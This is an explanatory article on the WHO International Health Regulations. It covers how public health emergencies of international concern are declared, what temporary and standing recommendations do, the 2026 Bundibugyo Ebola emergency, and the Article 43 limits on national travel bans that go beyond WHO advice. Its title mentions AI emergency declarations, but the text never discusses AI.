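# WHO temporary recommendations and states' excess measures in declared emergencies, and what an AI emergency declaration could compel

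## What is an international health emergency declaration?

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal finding by the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) that an extraordinary event endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General makes the finding under a set of binding rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), and has done so nine times since 2009: three times for Ebola, twice for mpox, and once each for influenza, polio, Zika and COVID-19. Each finding comes with temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice on what governments should do at their borders and at home.

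WHO is a specialised agency of the United Nations, founded in 1948. Its constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work". KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, describes this role as the core of WHO's mandate in its background page *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The member states meet once a year as the World Health Assembly, which adopts rules and appoints the Director-General. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has held that post since 2017. Governments control borders and airports, and WHO can neither close an airport nor keep one open.

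### The International Health Regulations

The Health Assembly adopted the current Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. The earlier rules dated from 1951 and covered only a short list of named diseases, by the end just cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a severe respiratory illness caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, was not on the list when it spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. China was slow to disclose the outbreak, and WHO at first had to rely largely on unofficial reports.

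The 2005 revision dropped the list. It defines "disease" as any illness or medical condition, whatever its origin or source, that could cause significant harm to humans, so a chemical leak or a radiological accident could in principle qualify. An "event" includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, even if no one is ill yet.

Under Article 2, states are to prevent and control the international spread of disease in ways that match the risk and "avoid unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". These aims can conflict, because states may see stopping travel as the obvious way to keep a disease out. A government that expects its neighbours to close their borders has a good reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, so the Regulations combine a duty to report early with limits on how other states may react. Those limits, mostly in Article 43, leave states considerable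 discretion.

### What counts as an emergency

A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that constitutes a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. "Extraordinary" is not defined, which leaves the Director-General wide discretion, and "potentially" sets a low bar for the need to coordinate.

In the most recent case, Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May 2026 over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola epidemics. WHO's statement announcing the decision, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gives reasons for each element.

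The numbers at that point were small, with eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. The event was extraordinary mostly because so much was unknown. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than health workers were seeing. At least four health workers had died, armed conflict made the area hard to work in, and no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus existed. The virus had also already spread internationally. Two travellers from the DRC, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours. The declaration addressed the need for international coordination in a single sentence.

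The outbreak turned out to be larger, as suspected. By November, there had been more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths, according to WHO figures cited in Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

### From notification to determination

The process normally starts with the state where the event occurs. Its health authorities assess the event with a decision tool annexed to the Regulations, which asks four questions:

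- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If a state answers yes to two of the questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must also notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox, regardless of the answers.

A government cannot block the process by staying silent. WHO may take up reports from other sources, such as the press or another state, and ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to reply. If it declines WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the risk is big enough. Under the original text of WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), WHO "may" do so, and the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should".

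If the Director-General thinks a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is under way, he must consult the affected state, and the two have 48 hours to agree on whether it is one. He then asks the Emergency Committee for its views on which temporary recommendations to issue and, if he and the state have not agreed, on whether the event is a PHEIC.

The Emergency Committee is a panel of outside experts whom the Director-General picks for each event from a standing roster. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee, but it may not delay the meeting. Neither the state nor the committee has a veto. The committee advises, and under Article 49 the Director-General "shall make the final determination". The same procedure applies to ending an emergency.

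In July 2022 the committee on mpox could not reach a consensus, and Tedros declared an emergency anyway. On 17 May 2026 he declared one before the committee had met. In all eight earlier cases, the committee had met first. He relied on the paragraph of Article 12 that deals with agreement between the Director-General and the affected states. Under that paragraph, the committee's task is to advise on recommendations. But another paragraph of Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before any determination, and he had no such advice to consider. Neither affected government seems to have objected, and WHO thanked both for their frankness.

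### The pandemic emergency

For most of the Regulations' history, an event either was a PHEIC or was not. During the negotiations after COVID-19, some states proposed an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC. The members rejected this and instead added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. The Health Assembly adopted the change in a package of amendments on 1 June 2024, which entered into force on 19 September 2025.

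A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that also meets all of several further conditions. It must be caused by a communicable disease, which excludes chemical and radiological events. The disease must have spread widely to and within several states, be exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough. The event must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies, not only health ministries.

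The Director-General first decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), then whether it is also a pandemic emergency, which is the higher level. In May 2026, Tedros decided that an event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. No event has reached the higher level so far.

### Rules, recommendations and statements

International bodies produce texts of very different legal weight, and news reports often mix them up.

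A binding rule creates a legal duty, such as the duty to notify WHO within 24 hours, and a state that fails to meet it breaks international law. But the Regulations contain no fines or sanctions, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if the states involved have accepted it.

A recommendation creates no such duty. The Regulations define both temporary recommendations, which belong to a declared emergency, and standing recommendations, which deal with continuing risks, as "non-binding advice". When WHO advised in May 2026 that no country should close its borders over Ebola, a government that closed them anyway did not break the law merely by ignoring the advice. It may have broken other rules, however, and WHO's advice is one of the things Article 43 requires a state to take into account. *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a summary table by the public health organisation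 Resolve to Save Lives, lists implementing WHO's recommendations among the obligations of states, which is hard to reconcile with the Regulations' definitions.

A political statement has no legal function, though it can have a large effect. The best-known example is from 11 March 2020, when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. He had already declared the PHEIC on 30 January, and his statement in March changed nothing in law because "pandemic" was not then a category with consequences under the Regulations. Much of the world still remembers it as the moment WHO declared the emergency.

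The declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a legal finding that only the WHO Director-General can make. It starts certain procedures but does not order any government to act.

### The emergencies so far

| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in late 2025 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
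| Zika and associated birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force on 25 November 2026 |

The status of the last entry comes from RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026), which reports that Tedros confirmed on 25 November, after the committee's third meeting, that the outbreak still met the conditions. There appears to have been no further declaration by that date.

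The emergencies vary widely in length. Zika's lasted less than ten months and polio's more than eleven years. Some serious outbreaks are not in the table. Committees met repeatedly on MERS, another coronavirus disease, and on yellow fever in 2016, and each time advised that the conditions for an emergency were not met.

### Which states the Regulations bind

Unlike most treaties, the Regulations bind states without ratification. Under WHO's constitution, regulations that the Health Assembly adopts bind every member that does not reject them, or enter a reservation, before a deadline. States outside WHO can also join, as the Holy See has done. Palestine's accession in December 2025 brought the number of parties to 197, including the United States.

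Not all states are parties to the same text of the International Health Regulations. Eleven rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. In their letters to WHO, seven of them gave procedural reasons. Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" that its legislative process was unfinished, Austria called its rejection preliminary, and Brazil promised to seek quick approval from its Congress. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States gave no such reasons. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time, so the list may shrink.

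Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 amendments, which shortened the timetable for future changes. The old timetable still applied to them, so the 2024 amendments could not bind them before 19 September 2026.

For a state that rejected the 2024 amendments, the older text remains in force, and it has no "pandemic emergency" category. But every pandemic emergency is by definition also a PHEIC, so such a state would still face a declared emergency.

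The position of the United States is harder to determine. It accepted the 2005 Regulations with a reservation about its federal system and did not reject the 2022 amendments, which grew out of its own proposals. It rejected the 2024 amendments in a note that WHO received on 17 July 2025. If the Regulations still bind the United States, the 2005 text as amended in 2014 and 2022 applies.

Whether they do depends first on whether the United States has left WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced the exit as complete on 22 January 2026, but lawyers are less sure. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress made leaving conditional on a year's notice and payment of what the country owed. On the day of the exit, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?* (Jerving, 2026) reported that $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 was outstanding,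 and quoted an expert who held that President Trump had not met the requirement.

There is also a broader dispute about whether any state may leave WHO, whose constitution has no withdrawal clause. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes the omission as deliberate but adds that the drafters acknowledged the possibility of withdrawal. A report by the Director-General concluded that states have no general right to withdraw, partly because WHO refused to accept the purported withdrawals of seven Soviet-bloc states in 1949 and 1950. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, pointed out that this conclusion affects Argentina most directly, since Argentina also sought to leave in 2025 and, unlike the United States, cannot rely on the 1948 terms. The forum also noted that the treaty depository still listed the United States as a party after the announced exit. WHO said only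 that the notification "raises issues" for its governing bodies to consider in February and May 2026.

Even a valid exit from WHO would not clearly end American duties under the Regulations, because a state can be a party to them without being a WHO member. Article 64 allows a non-member that "has become a party" to withdraw by giving notice, with effect six months later. Read literally, this includes former members, so the United States would stay bound until it withdrew from the Regulations specifically. A narrower reading limits the clause to states that joined the Regulations from outside WHO. On that reading, American obligations came from WHO membership and ended with it. The literal reading seems somewhat stronger, since the clause sets no condition on how a state became a party, but no provision deals expressly with a member that leaves. If the exit failed because of the unpaid dues,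 the United States is still a member and remains bound by the Regulations.

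## What does the declaration legally trigger?

Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) obliges the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations. It also lets WHO share outbreak information that it would otherwise have to keep confidential. Since September 2025, it has also obliged WHO to help states obtain vaccines, medicines and other supplies. It does not oblige any government to adopt a particular health measure. Most of the binding duties in the International Health Regulations (IHR) apply with or without an emergency.

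### Duties that apply without a declaration

Every state party must be able to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks. The Regulations call these abilities core capacities. They include surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, and facilities for assessing ill travellers at designated airports and ports. States grade themselves each year with a standard questionnaire and report the result to the World Health Assembly. WHO's Director-General told governments in a letter, *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), that the old questionnaire would stay in use for 2026, partly because some states had rejected the 2024 amendments and others had until September 2026 to adapt their laws.

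The duty to notify WHO within 24 hours also comes before any declaration, since the Director-General needs the information to decide whether to make one. After the first notice, the state must keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and an account of the measures it has taken.

The rules that protect travellers apply at all times too. Officials must apply health measures openly and without discrimination, and they usually need travellers' informed consent before examining or vaccinating them. A government also doesn't have to wait for a declaration to take stricter measures than WHO advises, because Article 43, which sets the conditions for those measures, covers any specific public health risk.

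### What the declaration adds

Under Article 15, the Director-General "shall issue" temporary recommendations once he determines that there is an emergency. Issuing them is mandatory, but he has wide discretion over what they contain and can even advise that no special measures are needed.

The declaration also allows WHO to share a state's outbreak reports with all other states without that state's agreement. WHO normally may not do this, though there are other exceptions, such as confirmed international spread. WHO may also offer the affected state further help, including experts to assess the situation on site.

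The 2024 amendments added duties on "relevant health products". The amended text, which WHO sent to governments with its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines these broadly, covering medicines, vaccines, tests, protective equipment and gene-based therapies. During any PHEIC, WHO must now assess which products states need and whether they can get them. It must also use or help set up schemes for sharing out supplies, and help states expand production if they ask.

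States' matching duties are weaker. They undertake to support these efforts when WHO or another state asks, but only as far as their laws and resources allow. This support includes encouraging companies on their territory to provide fair access to their products. No provision obliges a manufacturer to sell or share anything. The eleven states that rejected the amendments do not have these duties.

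Declaring a pandemic emergency adds almost nothing to this list, since the Regulations attach the same powers and duties to it as to any other PHEIC. The declaration could matter more under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Once that treaty takes effect, manufacturers that join its supply scheme are to give WHO rapid access to about a fifth of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency.

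### What WHO may recommend

Temporary recommendations are meant to reduce the international spread of disease and minimise interference with international traffic. The Director-General may address them to the affected state, to other states, or to both.

Before issuing temporary recommendations, the Director-General must consider the criteria in Article 17, which include the views of the states directly concerned, the committee's advice, scientific principles and evidence, international standards, and the work of other international bodies. In an urgent case he may give less attention to the last two. He must also consider measures that are no more restrictive of traffic and trade, and no more intrusive to people, than any reasonably available alternative that would give the appropriate level of protection. This necessity test has the most legal content of the criteria. The 2024 amendments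 added the availability of health products to the list.

Article 18 lists the advice WHO may give states. For people, WHO may advise no measures at all, or it may advise checks of travel history, medical examinations, proof of vaccination, required vaccination, observation, quarantine, isolation and contact tracing. The stricter options are to refuse entry to people who are infected or may have been exposed, to keep healthy people out of affected areas, or to restrict departures from those areas. For baggage, cargo, vehicles and goods, the options range from checks of documents and routes, through inspection and disinfection, to quarantine, destruction, and refusal of entry or departure.

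WHO can therefore recommend quite severe travel restrictions. It usually advises against them, but it bases that advice on the particular disease, and the Director-General can judge differently in the next emergency.

A recommendation is not binding, but it can change what is lawful. States may demand only certain health documents from international travellers, and a WHO recommendation can add to the list. According to WHO, in November 2025 states could require proof of vaccination against only two diseases, yellow fever and polio. The Regulations themselves provide for the yellow fever certificate, while the polio certificate comes from temporary recommendations.

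Nannini and Burci (2024) argue in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* that WHO's advice has another indirect effect, serving as a benchmark for national measures. States are expected, though not obliged, to do at least as much as WHO recommends, and may do more under Article 43. Nannini is a legal officer at WHO, writing in a personal capacity, and Burci teaches international law in Geneva.

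### The Ebola recommendations of 2026

WHO issued interim "WHO advice" with its Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026 and planned to refine it after the Emergency Committee met. The formal recommendations followed on 22 May. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the advice depends on how close a state is to the outbreak.

| States | WHO's risk assessment, 22 May | Main advice on borders |
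|---|---|---|
| DRC and Uganda | Very high (DRC), high (Uganda) | Screen travellers on departure; stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad |
| States sharing a land border with them | High | Step up surveillance at land crossings; prepare airports and ports for suspected cases |
| All other states | Low | Inform arriving travellers; be ready to detect and treat those with unexplained fever |

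WHO set a minimum for exit screening at every airport, port and land crossing in the DRC and Uganda. Staff were to give travellers a questionnaire about possible exposure, take their temperature, and assess anyone with a fever more fully. People whose symptoms fitted the disease and contacts of patients were not to travel, except by medical evacuation. Health workers were to monitor the contacts for 21 days, the upper end of the incubation period.

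Most of the document concerns the response inside the two countries rather than at their borders. WHO asked the two governments to coordinate the response from an emergency centre under the head of state or another senior authority, to pay health workers on time, and to supply food and money to people whose movements they restricted. It asked for trained burial teams that would let families attend. It also warned that GeneXpert, a widely used testing platform, cannot detect this virus.

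WHO advised neighbouring states to treat even a single suspected case, a contact of a case or a cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency, including by formally declaring one under national law, and to investigate within 24 hours. If any state other than the DRC and Uganda found a case, the advice for those two countries would apply to it as well, without a new decision by WHO.

WHO also asked the DRC and Uganda to report cases daily, and other states to report them immediately. It asked all states to report any measure affecting international traffic and to send a quarterly account of how they were carrying out the recommendations. Some of these requests overlap with binding duties, because states already have to send case data and Article 43 requires them to report certain border measures.

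The quarterly account has no such backing. Nannini and Burci point out that the Regulations contain no mechanism for monitoring whether states follow recommendations, and WHO's annual report to the Health Assembly gives only combined figures, broken down at most by region. Quarterly accounts could help fill that gap, but a government that ignores the recommendations can also ignore the request to report on them.

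The wording on travel bans is surprisingly weak. For neighbouring states, WHO wrote that neither suspending flights or waterway routes nor denying entry to travellers from affected states is recommended "at the time these temporary recommendations are issued". The version for more distant states omits waterways. Read literally, this wording means only that WHO declined to recommend bans, not that it advised against them. Four days later, WHO published *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026), seven pages of practical guidance for states without a land border with the affected areas, on matters such as staff training, traveller forms and vehicle disinfection.

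By late August the DRC had reported 5,794 confirmed cases, while Uganda had reported 20 and had completed a 42-day monitoring period. The updated recommendations of 24 August, in WHO's *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), left only the DRC in the highest-risk group and marked each item as new, modified or extended. WHO newly asked the DRC to let foreign responders in and out quickly, speed up customs clearance for supplies, and investigate every death outside a treatment centre. It also added a section on social measures, mass gatherings and movement within the country.

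On 28 August, WHO still advised "against any restriction of travel to, or trade with, affected countries" (WHO, 2026). In November it updated the recommendations again, presenting the new set as a call for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026).

The dates of these updates do not quite fit the Regulations. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. The May set was due to expire on 22 August, two days before the next one appeared. The August set was due to expire on 24 November, the day before Tedros confirmed that the emergency was continuing. Unless he extended the recommendations separately, none were in force during these short gaps. This probably made no practical difference, but it suggests WHO does not treat the time limits as very strict.

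### Polio and the outer time limit

The polio emergency raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Under Article 15, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. The Assembly normally meets every May, so the limit falls between one and two years after a declaration. WHO declared polio an emergency on 5 May 2014, so the limit fell in May 2015, but WHO was still extending the recommendations ten years later.

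According to WHO's statements after the polio committee's meetings, the committee advises about every three months that the spread of polio is still an emergency. The Director-General accepts the advice and extends the recommendations for another three months. By December 2023 the committee had met 37 times.

This practice fits the outer limit only if each confirmation counts as a new determination and restarts the time limit. That reading seems strained, because the limit would then never take effect while the Director-General keeps confirming the emergency, and an outer limit matters only in a long emergency. But as with polio, WHO kept issuing temporary recommendations for COVID-19 after the limit would have fallen on the plainer reading, in May 2021. Governments have little reason to challenge such extensions, because the recommendations are not binding.

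The polio recommendations are also unusual in their content, because WHO asks the affected states to impose broad travel restrictions. A state where wild poliovirus is circulating and could spread abroad should ensure that residents, and visitors who stay longer than four weeks, receive a dose of vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before they travel internationally. Anyone leaving at short notice should get a dose before departure. The state should give travellers a vaccination certificate and stop residents who cannot show one from leaving.

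In the Ebola emergency, WHO also asked affected states to stop people from leaving, but only patients, suspected patients and their contacts. The polio advice covers whole populations, and nearly everyone it affects is uninfected. The difference makes sense because travellers can meet the polio condition with a single dose of vaccine. No vaccine was approved for the Bundibugyo virus, so a similar rule would have amounted to a ban on leaving the country. In both emergencies, WHO asked for restrictions at departure, where officials can check a limited group of travellers, and did not ask other states to refuse those travellers entry.

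### Standing recommendations

For risks that last for years, WHO can issue standing recommendations on measures for routine or periodic use. It can do so without a current or past emergency, and the Regulations set no expiry date for them. During the negotiations that led to the 2024 amendments, a proposal to delete "non-binding" from the definitions of both temporary and standing recommendations failed.

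The procedure is slower, however. The Director-General must first consult a Review Committee, a panel of independent experts that he convenes. He must then submit the recommendations to the Health Assembly for consideration. Nannini and Burci think the drafters probably wanted some political oversight of advice that could affect travel and trade for a long time. The Regulations do not specify what the Assembly should do with the recommendations.

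Tedros issued WHO's first standing recommendations in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox. He had ended both emergencies in May, but the temporary recommendations stayed in place until August, as Article 15 allows. The new advice mostly asked states to keep systems running, including national plans and the reporting of deaths and virus sequences for COVID-19, and laboratory testing and surveillance for mpox.

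The standing recommendations for COVID-19 originally ran until 30 April 2025, and those for mpox until 20 August 2024. Six days before the mpox set was due to end, Tedros declared mpox an emergency again. WHO then extended the standing mpox recommendations by a year and issued temporary ones, so states had two sets of advice for the same disease. WHO issued another set of temporary recommendations on 27 February 2025, according to its *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025). These end dates have all passed, so any standing recommendations for COVID-19 or mpox that still apply in late 2026 do so because WHO later extended them.

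Standing recommendations would be the obvious way to end the polio emergency. In December 2023 the polio committee acknowledged concerns about the emergency's length and raised the possibility of a Review Committee on standing recommendations, but polio was still a PHEIC almost two years later.

### How consistent has WHO's travel advice been?

*An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023) was the first comparison of WHO's travel and trade advice across emergencies. It covers the temporary recommendations from all seven PHEICs up to that point, from H1N1 influenza in 2009 to the first mpox emergency, and examines the clarity and consistency of both the advice and the process behind it.

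A study prompted by COVID-19 found WHO's guidance so unclear and inconsistent that it was difficult to interpret and to relate to states' obligations under the Regulations. WHO first recommended against "any travel or trade restriction" but changed its advice as the pandemic went on, and virtually every country adopted travel measures anyway.

Some changes in WHO's advice are reasonable, because diseases differ and WHO learns more about each one as an outbreak develops. Unclear wording is harder to defend, because states need to understand the advice to know whether they are going beyond it.

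The Ebola texts of 2026, which appeared after the study, have the same weakness. Within about three months, WHO told countries not to close their borders, then wrote that flight suspensions and entry denials were not recommended for the time being, and then advised against any travel restrictions. Taken literally, that last advice contradicts WHO's own recommendations, which included keeping contacts of patients from travelling abroad. The May set also asked states to discourage travel to affected areas. A reader can work out that, roughly, WHO wants states to stop people at high risk from travelling and let everyone else through, but WHO could have said so in one sentence and repeated it each time.

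The comparison is a study of texts, so it cannot show how much the unclear wording contributed to states' decisions. Governments may well have closed their borders just as fast if the advice had been clear.

### Effects in national law

National law can attach further legal effects to a declaration. Governments also cite declarations as a reason for using powers they already have. On 31 January 2020, the day after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, the Italian government declared a national state of emergency for six months and cited WHO's decision in the preamble. The powers it used came from Italian civil protection law.

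Brazil went further and tied its law to WHO's declaration. Its COVID-19 statute of February 2020 authorised measures such as isolation, quarantine and compulsory testing, and let the health minister decide how long the national emergency would last, as long as it did not outlast WHO's. The limit made no difference, because Brazil ended its emergency in 2022, about a year before WHO ended its own.

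American quarantine rules contain a similar link. Federal officials can detain a person who has been infected but is not yet contagious if the disease would be likely to cause a public health emergency once it spread. In 2017, CDC, the American public health agency, defined "public health emergency" to include any communicable disease event that WHO has determined to be a PHEIC or for which it has issued temporary or standing recommendations. An event could also meet the definition in other ways that didn't depend on WHO, including a determination by CDC's own director.

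The American entry ban during the Ebola emergency of 2026 did not need WHO's declaration as a legal basis. The government relied on a domestic statute, as the title of the Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026) indicates. Section 362 lets health officials suspend entry from a country when there is a serious danger that a communicable disease there will be brought into the United States, and it does not mention WHO. CDC's *Order suspending entry of certain persons from DRC, Uganda, and South Sudan* (2026) records that the agency amended the order on 22 May, the day WHO issued its recommendations, and continued the ban in June, July and August.

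## How far may a state go beyond WHO's advice?

A state may go further than WHO advises, and even refuse entry to travellers, if it meets the conditions in Article 43 of the International Health Regulations (IHR). The measure must have a scientific basis, and there must be no milder, reasonably available measure that would protect the country well enough. A state that turns travellers away must also give WHO its reasons. No court or tribunal seems to have ruled on what the article means, and lawyers disagree about how much it allows.

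*The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed reading of the article. It came from a meeting of fourteen academic specialists in international health law in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in April 2019. They interpreted the article under the Vienna Convention of 1969, the treaty that sets out how to interpret treaties. Their reading is scholarship and does not bind governments.

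### Which measures the article permits

Paragraph 1 allows "additional health measures" in response to a specific public health risk or a declared emergency. A measure can qualify if it gives at least as much health protection as WHO's recommendations, or if it is one that certain other articles would normally forbid. Those articles protect, for example, aircraft seeking to land, goods in transit, and travellers who would have to be vaccinated to enter a country. They don't cover refusing to admit people because of where they have been, so such a refusal must meet the health protection test.

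In either case, the measure must comply with the state's own law and its other international obligations, and must otherwise be consistent with the Regulations. It must also be no more restrictive, invasive or intrusive than "reasonably available alternatives" that would achieve "the appropriate level of health protection". A similar test applies to WHO's own recommendations.

Suppose a country could either refuse travellers from an outbreak area or admit them and check on them daily for three weeks. If the checks would protect the country well enough and it has the staff to do them, refusing entry fails the test. If it lacks the staff, daily checks may not be a reasonably available alternative. The answer therefore depends on the disease and on the country's health service.

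### What evidence the state needs

Under paragraph 2, states "shall base their determinations upon" scientific principles, the available scientific evidence of a risk to human health, and any specific guidance or advice from WHO. If that evidence is insufficient, they may use the available information, including from WHO and other international bodies.

The Regulations define scientific principles as accepted fundamental laws and facts of nature, and scientific evidence as information that provides a level of proof by established methods. A government facing a new virus may have many principles to draw on but very little evidence. The article does not specify how much evidence is enough.

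### Reporting, review and consultation

Stricter duties apply when a measure significantly interferes with international traffic. Significant interference "generally means" refusing entry or departure to travellers, goods or vehicles, or delaying them, for more than 24 hours. Habibi and colleagues think the word "generally" means a shorter delay could also count if a state applied it widely enough.

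A state does not need WHO's permission for such a measure, but it must inform WHO within 48 hours of implementing it, unless a WHO recommendation already covers it. It must also provide the public health rationale and the relevant scientific information, which WHO then shares with other states.

After assessing the information, WHO "may request that the State Party concerned reconsider" the measure. The article does not require the state to withdraw it, contrary to some commentary, and WHO has no power to suspend or annul a national measure.

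The state must review any additional measure within three months, even one that barely affects traffic, taking account of WHO's advice and the scientific criteria. A state affected by the measure may ask for consultations to clarify the science and find a solution acceptable to both sides. Under its last paragraph, the article may also apply to measures concerning travellers to mass gatherings.

Governments have often neglected the reporting duty. According to the official review of the H1N1 influenza emergency, which Habibi and colleagues cite, no state that took additional measures informed WHO on its own initiative. During the West African Ebola epidemic, only 40% of states answered when WHO asked for their reasons. Some replied that their measures were not "health-related" and therefore fell outside the Regulations. That is a poor argument for a travel ban meant to keep out a disease,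 since the Regulations define a health measure as any procedure that states apply to prevent disease from spreading, except law enforcement and security measures.

The same epidemic led a panel of outside experts reviewing WHO's performance to ask for a study of sanctions against states that imposed unjustified measures. A United Nations panel raised the possibility of compensation. The committee that reviewed the Regulations after the epidemic rejected sanctions, partly because states had deliberately left them out when they negotiated the text in 2004 and 2005. It suggested instead that WHO publish the measures of states that failed to report, justify, review or reconsider them. The five-year plan that the World Health Assembly approved in 2018 did not explicitly take up that suggestion.

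### What the 2024 amendments changed

The 2024 amendments made only one substantive change to Article 43, in the paragraph on consultation. A state affected by another state's measure could already ask that state to consult. It may now make the request directly or through the Director-General, who may also help the two sides talk. Information they share in the consultation must stay confidential unless the states involved agree otherwise.

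The amendments did not change the conditions for taking a measure, the 48-hour deadline or WHO's power to ask for reconsideration. Proposals to narrow states' discretion failed. The amendments also created a committee of all states parties to help with implementation, but its mandate is expressly "non-punitive", and it cannot rule that a travel ban is unlawful.

Confidentiality may make governments more willing to discuss weak evidence, but it may also prevent travellers, airlines and other affected states from ever learning why a ban stayed in place.

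### Can a measure be lawful if WHO advised against it?

On its face, the text allows a state to go beyond WHO's advice. WHO's recommendations are non-binding, and the permission to seek "greater" protection than WHO recommends would mean little if it covered only measures WHO had already endorsed.

Habibi and colleagues argue that a state can rely on WHO's guidance for an additional measure only if WHO has positively recommended it. They also argue that a measure must rest on all the bases in paragraph 2, because the text joins them with "and". Taken to its limit, this reading would come close to giving WHO a veto, since a government can hardly base a ban on advice not to impose one.

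The International Health Regulations say states must "base" their decisions about excess measures on WHO's advice, among other things, whereas other articles use the stricter "conform". The Stellenbosch Consensus infers from this that states keep a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room for their own judgement. The most workable reading is probably that a government must consider WHO's advice seriously and have good scientific reasons for departing from it.

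### Who decides how much protection is appropriate?

The least-restrictive test depends on "the appropriate level of health protection", but Article 43 does not specify who sets that level. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the wording alone does not settle the question.

There are good reasons to let the state choose its own level of health protection. Article 3 recognises its sovereign right to make health laws, and a state bound to WHO's level could never seek a higher one. But a state that may choose any level can choose zero risk. Almost no alternative to a closed border achieves that, so the test would exclude very little.

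Article 2 partly answers this question by requiring responses to be "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks". Under that rule, a state could choose a high level of protection, but not one out of all proportion to the danger. Its treatment of similar risks would also be relevant. A government has a weaker case for strict measures if it demands near-zero risk from foreign visitors but accepts more from its own diplomats.

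### How much precaution is allowed?

Paragraph 2 lets a government act before the evidence is complete, but the government must cite information about the risk. Habibi, Hoffman and the other members of the Stellenbosch group argued in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that states may not take additional measures purely as a precaution. In the longer Stellenbosch Consensus they ask for a rational and proportional connection between the aim of a measure and the evidence for it. Scientists need not be unanimous, but the evidence must withstand scrutiny by public health standards.

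The three-month review also affects how far a state may go, because a ban that was defensible in the first week of an outbreak, when nobody knew how the disease spread, may no longer be after three months of data. New evidence can also strengthen the case for a restriction.

### What human rights law adds

Additional measures must comply with a state's other international obligations, so a ban that passes the scientific tests can still be unlawful. The Regulations have rules on discrimination and consent, and they also require states to respect travellers' dignity and human rights. A state may compel quarantine only where there is evidence of an imminent public health risk, and only as far as necessary to control it.

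The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty on these questions, bars states from arbitrarily excluding people from their own country. Foreigners generally have no right to enter, so governments often close the border to them first. Quarantine restricts the liberty of both citizens and foreigners, so the state must show that it is necessary and not arbitrary. States also may not send refugees back to persecution.

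A measure can treat nationals and foreigners differently without discriminating unlawfully. Immigration law routinely makes that distinction. But health officials cannot tell from a passport whether someone has been exposed to a virus, so a government that relies on nationality needs some other reason for doing so.

### Did the COVID-19 travel bans break the Regulations?

In the *Lancet* article, the Stellenbosch scholars concluded that many countries were violating the Regulations by restricting travel from China. They considered the restrictions unsupported by science and noted that WHO had advised against them. Habibi and colleagues added that more than two thirds of the states with additional measures had reportedly failed to inform WHO. A failure to report is much easier to establish than a breach of the least-restrictive test, because no one has to judge how well a ban works.

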